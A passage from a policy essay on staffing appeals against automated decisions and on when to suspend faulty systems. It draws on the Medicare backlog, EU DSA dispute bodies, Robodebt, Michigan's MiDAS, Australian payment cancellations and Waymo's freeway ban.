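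Suppose the agency rewrites its letters so that people understand they can appeal, and the share appealed doubles to 14%. The same 100 reviewers now face 840 appeals a day, and after ten working days the queue is over 4,000 appeals instead of 200. The agency would need to hire 110 more reviewers to keep up. An agency that can't afford to do that has a reason to keep its letters vague, so a law that requires better notice should also deal with the cost of the extra appeals.

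Institutions need more reviewers than the average day's appeals require, because appeals arrive unevenly and reviewers can't carry unused hours from a quiet day over to a busy one.

The time per case is the easiest number for managers to manipulate. If they cut each review from 90 minutes to 80, the same 100 reviewers can finish 450 cases a day and the queue starts to shrink. The agency's statistics would improve even if Nadia lost the ten minutes she had been using to read the payslips.

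### The Medicare hearing backlog

American hospitals spent years waiting for Medicare appeals to be decided. A hospital can appeal when Medicare decides that it should not have paid for a treatment. After two reviews on paper, the hospital can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Federal law gives the judge 90 days to decide.

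The office received 59,600 appeals in fiscal 2011 and more than 384,000 in fiscal 2013, according to a 2016 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. Mondaq lists several likely causes of the increase, including more people joining Medicare, new payment rules and more appeals from state Medicaid programmes. The hospitals mainly blamed a new audit programme, in which private contractors searched old claims for mistaken payments and kept a percentage of what Medicare recovered. The contractors had to return their fee if they lost an appeal, but the hospitals thought the contractors still had good reason to challenge doubtful cases.

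More than 886,000 Medicare appeals were pending in 2015, according to *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports* in Becker's Hospital Review. The appeals court warned that some could take a decade or more. After 90 days a hospital could skip the judge and go to the next level, the Departmental Appeals Board, but the board had a backlog too. Medicare could start taking back the disputed money before the hearing, so a small provider might run out of cash while it waited.

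The American Hospital Association and three hospitals sued HHS in 2014. In December 2016, Judge James Boasberg ordered HHS to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. The appeals court set that order aside in 2017 because Boasberg had not established that HHS could lawfully comply. HHS had said it could meet the deadlines only by paying claims without checking whether they were valid.

In 2018 Congress raised the hearing office's annual budget from about $107 million to $182 million. HealthLeaders reported that the office planned to hire about 80 more judges and expected to catch up during fiscal 2022. In November 2018 Boasberg issued a new order with the same end date. According to the American Hospital Association's *HHS still ahead of schedule to reduce appeals backlog*, it required HHS to cut the starting backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19% in fiscal 2019, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2021, eliminate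 it in 2022, and report to the court every quarter. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported that HHS had passed the 75% target by June 2021, three months early, and HHS's *Defendant’s Status Report* (2022) confirmed that it had met the first three targets.

| Date | Appeals pending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More than 886,000 | Becker's Hospital Review |
| 30 September 2018 | 417,198 | Becker's Hospital Review |
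| 31 December 2020 | 131,961 | Mondaq |
| 30 June 2021 | 86,063 | American Hospital Association |
| 31 December 2021 | 52,641 | HHS |

In September 2022, HHS said it was unlikely to meet the final target of zero backlog by the end of the fiscal year and asked the court to change the order, according to *HHS must eliminate Medicare appeals backlog, AHA says* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospitals would accept only a modest extension. An office that receives appeals every day will always have some pending, so a limit on how long each appeal may wait would have been closer to the law's 90-day deadline.

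The new judges account for only part of the decline since 2015. More than half of it came before October 2018, by which time few of them could have decided many cases. HHS had offered hospitals 68% of the disputed sum to drop appeals about short hospital stays. According to JD Supra, it also used settlement conferences and statistical sampling, in which a judge examines some of a provider's claims and applies the result to the rest. Far fewer cases were also arriving, since appeals against the audit contractors fell from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018, according to Becker's. The court order probably helped by making HHS report its progress in public, but the extra money came about five years after the surge.

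### "Sufficient human resources" under the Platform Work Directive

Article 10(2) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for overseeing automated decisions and evaluating their effects. It doesn't set a number, and it may not cover the staff who answer appeals, although a platform with too few of these staff will miss the two-week limit in Article 11. National authorities could reasonably expect platforms to have enough staff for both oversight and appeals.

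Suppose Marta's platform suspends 300 accounts a week and 90 couriers ask for a review. A reviewer needs two hours to check the location log, the customer's complaint and the courier's photographs, so the reviews take 180 hours a week. The platform has two reviewers, who each spend 30 hours a week on cases. At two hours a case, they finish 30 reviews a week and leave 60 couriers waiting. If the platform's records show that they answered each week's 90 requests within two weeks, they spent an average of only 40 minutes on each. An inspector who checked only whether the platform met its deadline would miss that the reviews were too short.

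To test whether the platform has enough staff, the inspector could ask for:

- the number of automated decisions, requests for review and replies in each week of the past year;
- the age of the oldest unanswered request;
- the hours that reviewers spent on reviews, taken from system logs, since their contracts won't show whether they also answered customers' calls;
- the platform's plan for a week with twice the usual number of requests.

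The inspector could then watch several reviews from start to finish, estimate how long a careful one takes, and put the numbers into the formula.

Some of this information may be hard to get. Platforms must give authorities details of their automated systems on request, along with figures such as the number of couriers and their average hours. The directive's list of figures doesn't include suspensions, appeals or reviewers. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 10 and 11 where personal data is concerned. They can use their investigative powers and impose fines up to the maximum under the GDPR, but they need capacity too. The directive requires countries to provide technical expertise for officials who check whether couriers are employees, but not for those who check reviews.

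Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has already carried out a similar test. Its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) explains how it assessed the centre, a new body for disputes between social media users and platforms. The regulator examined the expected number of disputes and the data behind that forecast, then compared the forecast with the centre's staffing and turnaround times. It also accepted the centre's plan to limit new cases temporarily if too many arrived, as long as users got notice and could go elsewhere.

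Such forecasts go out of date quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, the centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), argues that people use such bodies once they know about them. The centre also began covering Instagram and account suspensions during that period, so awareness explains only part of the growth. An inspector would need to repeat the test at least once a year.

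### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Appeals Centre is part of a system that the EU set up in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 20 lets users complain to a platform free of charge for at least six months after it removes a post, suspends an account or takes a similar decision. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator CTU. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

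Platforms handle most appeals themselves. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek report on the same figures, gives a total of 165 million internal complaints, 30% of which succeeded.

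At two hours per complaint, reviewing 165 million complaints over two years would take about 110,000 people, each working 1,500 hours a year. At two minutes per complaint, it would take about 1,800. Article 20 doesn't specify how long a review should take, so a platform can choose almost any staffing level between those figures and still say that people take part in its reviews.

The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and complete enough to process. It made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. When it could examine the disputed content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. In 72% of its decisions, however, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these default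 decisions would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but that rate would reflect platforms' failure to supply content as much as their mistakes.

The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms sent so few files. It agreed with the platform in about two thirds of the cases it reviewed. Those cases may not be typical, but many users who won by default might have lost if the centre had reviewed their cases.

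User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had similar problems in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. In cases that required access to restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights, but the body's Austrian counterpart also reported that the platforms' complicated registration process hindered about 44% of admissible cases. A dispute body can therefore have plenty of reviewers and still be unable to review much, because the platform has nobody assigned to find the file.

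Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Eder and colleagues found that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users got what they asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and in fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026), prepared by outside researchers, concludes that the system works but needs clearer law and better cooperation. It covers five problem areas, including the exchange of case files, fees and the implementation of decisions. On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence about the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027.

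### Who pays for the review

Somebody has to pay for the reviewers, and each source of money affects how they work.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own budget | The deployer saves money by making fewer mistakes | It can also save money by cutting reviewers |
| Levy on all deployers | Steady income that no single deployer controls | Careful deployers pay for careless ones |
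| Public funds | Reviewers don't depend on the companies they judge | Legislators may respond slowly, and taxpayers pay for companies' mistakes |
| Fee per case | Income grows with the number of appeals | The review body earns more by taking more cases |

Under the Digital Services Act, the deployer pays for internal complaints from its own budget, while fees per case mainly fund outside disputes. Countries may also set up or support dispute bodies. A system can combine sources of funding. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, is funded by a levy on financial firms and a charge per case.

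According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms generally pay the outside body's fee whether they win or lose, unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The fee may not exceed the body's costs. ADR Center, an Italian body, charges a platform €500 for a standard decision that takes up to two hours and up to €1,500 for a complex one, according to its price list, *Service Fees*. If the platform reverses its own decision first, it pays €250. Appeals Centre Europe planned to charge platforms €95 a case, according to NTD's *European Body Set Up to Resolve Disputes With TikTok, YouTube, and Facebook*.

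The fee a platform pays for each outside review can determine whether preventing mistakes saves it money. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 10,000 accounts a year, and 500 of the users go to an outside body. For €100,000, the platform could hire people to check suspensions and prevent half of the mistakes, which would also halve the number of outside cases to 250. At €95 a case, it would save only €23,750 in fees, so it has no financial reason to hire them. At €500 a case, it would save €125,000, which is more than the checks would cost.

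However, a platform that must pay even when it wins cannot avoid the cost of weak claims by deciding more carefully. Fiala and Husovec tested a different rule in a laboratory experiment. Complainants paid a substantial fee and got it back if they won, and the provider paid for the dispute only if it lost. Providers decided more accurately under this rule. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that the first draft of the act followed this model, but the final version made the user's fee nominal and optional.

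Competition then eliminated the fee, because users can choose among eleven bodies and one that charges them loses cases to the others. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an association of the platforms that pay for the disputes, argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality.

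Free access does seem to attract many ineligible claims, which made up nearly half of the Appeals Centre's disputes. But the platforms lost most of the cases that the centre could examine, so free filing has not filled it with hopeless claims. The experiment also made decisions binding, which the act does not. Fees can keep good claims out, too. EuropaWire (2012) reported that monthly filings rose by 80% when the body that handles disputes over .eu internet addresses halved its basic fee in 2012. It is unclear how many of the additional claims deserved to succeed, but the old fee had evidently deterred many people.

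Fees may also bias the dispute bodies. ADR Center earns nothing from an inadmissible case and €500 from a standard decision, which gives it a reason to accept doubtful cases. A body that competes for users may want a reputation for siding with them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service*, the German judge Daniel Holznagel sees a risk of bias in favour of platforms, which can steer users towards a body they prefer by accepting more of its decisions.

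Charging platforms only when they lose would make them pay for their mistakes but not for weak claims against them. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new body, says that platforms will pay the costs of decisions against them. But a body that earned nothing when the platform won would have a strong reason to find against the platform. The Irish regulator checked that Appeals Centre staff do not earn more by deciding more cases or reaching particular outcomes. That protects individual reviewers from financial pressure, but the centre still needs enough fees to survive.

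A regulator could avoid much of this by separating what platforms pay from what bodies receive. Platforms would pay into a common fund, with a higher charge for each case they lost. The fund would assign cases at random and pay all bodies the same amount for similar work, whatever the outcome. Users would lose their choice of body, but bodies could not attract cases by favouring one side.

### Triage and AI-assisted review

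An office can also reduce the hours each case takes. Suppose 120 of the benefits agency's 420 daily appeals concern a date or amount that one document can settle. If reviewers spend half an hour on each of these and 90 minutes on each of the others, the day's work falls from 630 hours to 510, and the existing staff can keep up with some time to spare.

In such triage, a hurried sorter may mistake a difficult case for a simple one, for example when a claimant writes badly and so appears to have no argument. The agency can limit the damage by letting staff use the short procedure only to grant appeals and sending all other appeals to a full review. It should also decide urgent cases first but set a maximum wait for the others, which a steady stream of urgent cases could otherwise delay indefinitely. The Medicare hearing office gave patients' own appeals priority over those of hospitals, which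 could usually cope with a delay more easily.

Asking the deployer to reconsider its decision before the outside review starts can save even more work. At User Rights, platforms corrected their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was about 2% at one platform and more than half at another. ADR Center's lower fee encourages this. But a platform may restore a threatening post to save €250, leaving the person it threatened worse off.

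AI can find the relevant payslip, or summarise or translate a long file. The Irish regulator accepted machine translation at Appeals Centre Europe on the understanding that the centre would check the quality and hire human translators where it was too low. If similar tools cut the benefits agency's reviews from 90 minutes to an hour, its 100 reviewers could finish 600 cases a day.

The main objection is that the reviewer may see only what the AI selected. If its summary of Ruth's file leaves out the month on her payslip, Nadia could approve the original mistake faster than before. The agency should give reviewers the original documents and test the summaries on files with known errors. The savings also may not last, because claimants can use AI to write appeals. If that raised the share appealed from 7% to 10.5%, the agency would receive 630 appeals a day and fall behind again.

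### When the deadline passes

A deadline has little effect if the deployer can miss it without consequence. Under default reversal, the affected person wins automatically when the deployer misses the deadline. The Appeals Centre's default decisions resemble this, but platforms can ignore them, and the centre reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

A binding default would be far more powerful but, like a stay, it could return a dangerous courier to work. Where that is a risk, the law could instead require overdue appeals to go to an outside reviewer, as it does when Medicare's private drug plans miss a deadline. The outside reviewer would also need enough staff, or the appeals would move to another queue, as the hospitals' appeals did.

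For benefits, a temporary default seems better than a final one. If the agency had not answered Ruth within ten working days, it would have to resume her payments until it did. Suppose 1,000 claimants are overdue, each receives €900 a month, and a quarter eventually lose. The agency would pay those 250 people €225,000 a month that it might never recover. That is much more than the salaries of the five missing reviewers, so the agency would have a strong reason to hire them. But it could also avoid these payments by refusing every remaining appeal on the ninth day, so an inspector would still have to check how long reviewers spent on each file.

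## Suspending a whole system after repeated complaints

Nadia reads Ruth's payslips, corrects the month on the café's entry and restarts her payments. The fraud model hasn't changed, so in April it stops the payments of other people whose employers made the same mistake. If it wrongly cuts off 40 people every month and nine of them win an appeal, the office makes 480 errors a year and corrects 108 of them.

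Successful appeals can even reduce the pressure to fix a system. Once Ruth has her money, she has little reason to keep arguing about payroll data. A deployer can exploit this by settling with anyone who goes to court, so that no judge ever rules on the system. To end the errors, somebody has to review the cases as a group and have the power to suspend the system for everyone.

### Recognising a pattern

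Twelve of the café workers appeal in March. If each appeal goes to a different caseworker, each caseworker sees and resolves a single odd payroll entry. The office can connect the appeals only if the caseworkers record them in the same way. A note such as "payroll issue, resolved" doesn't help. A common code for "wages filed under the wrong month", stored with the employer's name and the model version, would let the office count similar cases every night. Tom's objection to the stop letters should get the same code. Someone also has to read the cases coded "other", because a new fault won't have a code yet.

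The office then has to decide how many similar cases should trigger action. Suppose it normally confirms four wrong-month errors a month, but in March it confirms the usual four plus nine from the café, 13 in all. If errors arrive independently, a code that averages four a month will reach eight by chance in about one month in 20, and twelve in about one month in 1,100. An office that watches 20 such codes would get about a dozen false alarms a year if it acted at eight, but only one every four or five years if it waited for twelve. It could therefore check a sample of files at eight and pause the model at twelve. It should write down both thresholds before it starts using the model, because a manager who first sees the 13 cases in April can easily find reasons why March was unusual.

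Complaint counts depend on how easy it is to complain, so an office that sends vague decision letters could stay below its own threshold for suspending the system. A wave of AI-written appeals could raise the count without any new errors, so the office should count confirmed errors rather than appeals received. It should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If reviewers find 20 errors in 200 such files, the true error rate among unappealed decisions is probably between 7% and 15%.

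### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers also have to decide when accumulating evidence justifies a stop. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the company paying for the trial and of the doctors running it. The committee compares the treatment groups' results at fixed intervals and then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Almost nobody else may see these results until the trial ends.

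Looking often creates a risk of stopping too soon. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If the committee applies the same test at five points during the trial, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stricter limits for the early looks. One common set, the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, keeps the overall risk at 5%:

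| Share of the planned data collected | Stop only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less often than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0005% |
| 40% | 0.13% |
| 60% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 4.2% |

The same plan guards against stopping too late. The committee meets on a schedule, so its reviews don't depend on someone being worried enough to call a meeting. Committees also often accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit, since they don't need to be certain that a drug kills people before they stop giving it. Some trials also have a futility rule, which ends them when they no longer have a realistic chance of showing a benefit.

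The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why someone has to look at the cases together. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. In 1989 the trial stopped using them after 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. A doctor whose patient died while taking one of the drugs could not have known that the drug caused the death, because people who have had a heart attack often die of heart trouble anyway.

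A benefits office could copy most of this. Its panel might include a statistician, a benefits lawyer and someone who represents claimants, none of whom report to the manager who chose the model. It would meet every month, and within two days of an alert. But a trial committee usually only advises, and the sponsor decides. That works in medicine partly because a sponsor who ignored a warning about deaths would be in serious trouble. The head of a benefits office may fear the consequences less, so either the panel should be able to order a pause itself, or a pause it recommends should take effect unless the head rejects it publicly and in writing.

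The office also lacks the trial's control group, but it can approximate one by having caseworkers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score.

### Triggers in European law

Under Article 11(3) of the Platform Work Directive, even a single infringement, such as Marta's suspension, obliges the platform to prevent repeats. Article 10(3) also imposes this duty when the platform's regular evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, so nobody needs to prove that a particular courier suffered discrimination. It also protects couriers who cannot rely on Article 11 because they count as business users.

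Both articles mention modifying the system or discontinuing its use, but only "if appropriate". The platform is the first to decide whether it is appropriate, has no deadline for deciding, and needs no outside approval to switch the system back on. However, the European Parliament and Council required platforms to give the results of the evaluation to workers' representatives, who can compare them with the complaints they have received.

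Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. "Reason to consider" requires much less than proof, so 13 coded errors in a month could well be enough. But "risk" here means harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so the office might argue that some wrongly stopped payments are acceptable in fraud control. The article doesn't specify who may end the suspension. These duties apply to a benefits model from December 2027, along with the other postponed duties.

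Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the act may complain to the market surveillance authority, even without a contract with the system's provider (Dziennik.pl, 2026). The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to change the decision or award money. Ruth would therefore still need to appeal in time.

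Such an authority can see patterns that a single office can't. If 20 regional offices bought the same model and each received two complaints about the same fault, no office would reach a threshold of 12, but the authority would have 40 complaints. This depends on the authority having been set up. Poland's parliament passed the law creating its authority on 3 July 2026, and a week later the president had not yet decided whether to sign it.

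### Ending non-compliant AI in US agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave American federal agencies 365 days to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, monitoring, human review and appeals. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these practices back through an earlier Biden administration memo to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

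The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs completed the paperwork for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The Department of Homeland Security documented its practices months late, and it is unclear how it managed the risks in the meantime, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

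An agency can also avoid the duty by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that the health department gave that label to two of its nearly 450 uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to 59%. Customs and Border Protection removed the label from a mobile identity tool without explanation and deleted the risk information it had published. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI which helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category. Agencies may also grant themselves waivers, which they must review every year, and small pilot programmes are exempt.

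The memo treats benefit fraud detection as high-impact by default, so it would cover a federal version of Ruth's model. But it creates no rights for the public, so it gives her no right to demand a suspension. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which is a large gap because some of the most harmful benefit systems have done little more than simple arithmetic.

### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

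Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and spent the other half on benefits would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If they had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, the scheme treated the A$500 as undeclared income and demanded repayment.

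Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so the ruling helped only one person and the scheme continued. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government dropped the debt before a judge could rule on the method.

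Ministers or senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. They stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. By then the government's chief legal adviser had concluded that the practice was unlawful, and another test case, Deanna Amato's, was about to end in her favour. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The later Royal Commission concluded that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

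Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS software in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' and employers' records, sent claimants a questionnaire about any discrepancy, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. It sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. People who never saw the accusation could hardly complain about it, so a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that the system worked.

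In April 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and that August the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. The agency later reviewed 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. Errors were less common with human involvement but still far too frequent, so Michigan needed to suspend more than the fully automated step.

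### Australia's paused benefit penalties

Another Australian case is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised benefit claimants who miss job-search appointments and other required activities. The most severe penalty cancels the payment and leaves the person without money for four weeks. Until 2022, officials had to cancel the payment if a claimant repeatedly failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so that officials could let someone keep the payment if, for instance, they missed a morning appointment but came in later that day.

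Nobody changed the software, which cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official inquiry, found that this unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

Trend monitoring would probably have missed the fault, because there were only about 36 cancellations a month nationwide and the treatment of claimants looked the same before and after the law changed. Quality checks also missed it. They tested for decisions that broke the rules, and both responsible agencies believed automatic cancellation complied with the rules. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. A monitoring panel therefore needs someone to compare the software with the current law, even when nobody is complaining.

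The employment department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. It waited nearly six weeks before formally asking for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and acted on 4 July. If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 of the 964 people lost their payments after the warning. The Ombudsman accepted that the department might not have had to act in September, but concluded that it knew enough by March and had left claimants to bear the risk. A threshold set in advance could have helped, such as a rule that cancellations stop within a week of written legal advice that they are probably unlawful.

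The department didn't announce the pause, so people who had already lost money had no way of learning that they might have a claim. The pause also covered only one legal ground for cancelling payments, and software cancelled another 45 people's payments on a different ground before the department paused those cancellations too in September. More pauses followed in March 2025. The welfare association ACOSS said the newly disclosed failures affected over 10,000 people.

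The Ombudsman recommended that the cancellations stay paused until the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had fixed the errors and set up systems to keep decisions lawful. Duggan, the department's head, set similar conditions in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* and promised human involvement in key decisions. The department restarted two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027. It also began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026.

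Duggan heads the department that ran the faulty system and also decides whether the conditions for restarting it are met, so the decision lacks the independence of a trial committee's. The department's past repairs also give some reason for caution. It found one software error in 2020 but didn't release a fix until 2023, and the fixes for that error and a later one caused a new fault that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

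### Waymo on California's freeways

On 18 May 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed construction lanes on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides, recalled its fleet for a software update and began returning to freeways in July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 5 November, three more cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

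California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The bar has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the bar is lifted. It can still gather evidence on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

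The failed return in July suggests that a restart should require more than testing an update on the incidents that led to the pause, because a company can do that and still miss a construction zone with a different layout. It would be safer to test on closures that the engineers haven't seen, restart in one area, and agree beforehand that another incursion ends the trial.

| System | Warning | Who could have halted it | What halted it | Time from warning to halt |
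|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government legal advice, late 2014 | Ministers and senior officials | Legal advice and a test case, November 2019 | About five years |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Lawsuit by claimants and a union, April 2015 | The unemployment agency | The agency, while facing the lawsuit | About four months |
| Australian payment cancellations | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | Head of the employment department | Head of the department, July 2024 | Almost ten months |
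| Waymo on freeways | Incidents on 18 May and 5 November 2026 | Waymo or the DMV | Waymo in May, the DMV in November | Under two weeks, then six days |

The warnings aren't strictly comparable, since Michigan's claimants were in trouble well before anyone sued. But Waymo's mistakes were visible from the road, and millions of people watched a video of one. The company also answered to a separate regulator, which had adopted rules in April that let it restrict part of a fleet's operations. In Australia, the officials who had to stop the benefit systems were also responsible for running them.

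### What a suspension costs

Suspending a system also affects the people it serves well. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways" (2026) reports that Waymo's cars are relatively safe and cause few significant injuries, and that their crash rate per million miles is falling. If they had half as many injury crashes on freeways as human drivers would, moving their freeway journeys to human drivers would turn 50 such crashes into 100. However, general crash data doesn't show how safe the cars are near construction crews. It also doesn't account for the fact that road workers, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to take the risk.

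The DMV limited what was lost by letting Waymo continue its service on ordinary streets. A benefits office can narrow a suspension in the same way. Suppose its model stops 400 monthly payments of €900, of which 360 are fraudulent and 40 belong to the café workers. The table shows how much the office would lose to fraud each month under three kinds of suspension, and how harmful each wrongly stopped payment would have to be to justify that loss.

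| Suspension | Fraudulent payments that continue | Monthly loss | Harm per wrong stop that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, with nothing in its place | 360 | €324,000 | €8,100 |
| Whole model, with caseworkers who find half the fraud | 180 | €162,000 | €4,050 |
| Only cases that depend on late payroll entries | 20 | €18,000 | €450 |

The narrow pause is by far the cheapest, but only if the office has identified the fault correctly. If it hasn't, the office should pause the whole model first and narrow the suspension once it knows more. The caseworkers' pay would add to the cost in the second row.

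That row also depends on having caseworkers available. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the US Agriculture Department describes staffing too thin even to keep a person involved alongside AI. An agency in that position could hardly take over the software's work. Staff who do take over may also make many mistakes, as the Michigan figures show. An office can check how well its staff would manage by having caseworkers decide one day's cases without the model every few months, then comparing the errors and delays.

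Pausing a system that imposes penalties is fairly easy, because people keep their payments. Pausing a system that approves new claims could leave thousands of applicants without payments, so the office would need a fallback, such as a basic payment to everyone who has proved their identity. Managers without a fallback will be reluctant to suspend the system even when the evidence against it is strong.

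### Complaints by unions and associations

An association can notice a pattern even when the deployer doesn't look for one. If 30 couriers report similar suspensions to their union, the union can compare dates, locations and software versions, and continue the case after the platform reinstates the courier who first complained. It can also complain in its own name, which gives members some protection from retaliation. A French human rights group did something similar for Uber drivers.

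Article 19 of the Platform Work Directive requires countries to let representatives, and organisations with a legitimate interest in couriers' rights, bring proceedings on behalf of one or several couriers. Article 13 requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable fees. Penalties must reflect how many workers an infringement affected, so 200 documented cases should lead to a higher penalty than a single case.

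Associations have interests of their own, and some want to abolish a system that its operator wants to repair. In Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), five Australian organisations called for an end to the whole compliance framework. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimated from its own analysis that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 isn't directly comparable because it covers a single legal ground over 27 months. An outside panel could settle such a dispute by examining a random sample of the cancellations included only in the larger figure.

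The five organisations also made practical objections that don't depend on abolishing anything. They reported that claimants routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties, and that automated payment suspensions had continued throughout the pause. All five sat on the reference group that the department consults about the framework, but the group could not stop the restart. A modest reform would let such a group require the department to publish an answer to each objection, with the evidence, before switching anything back on.
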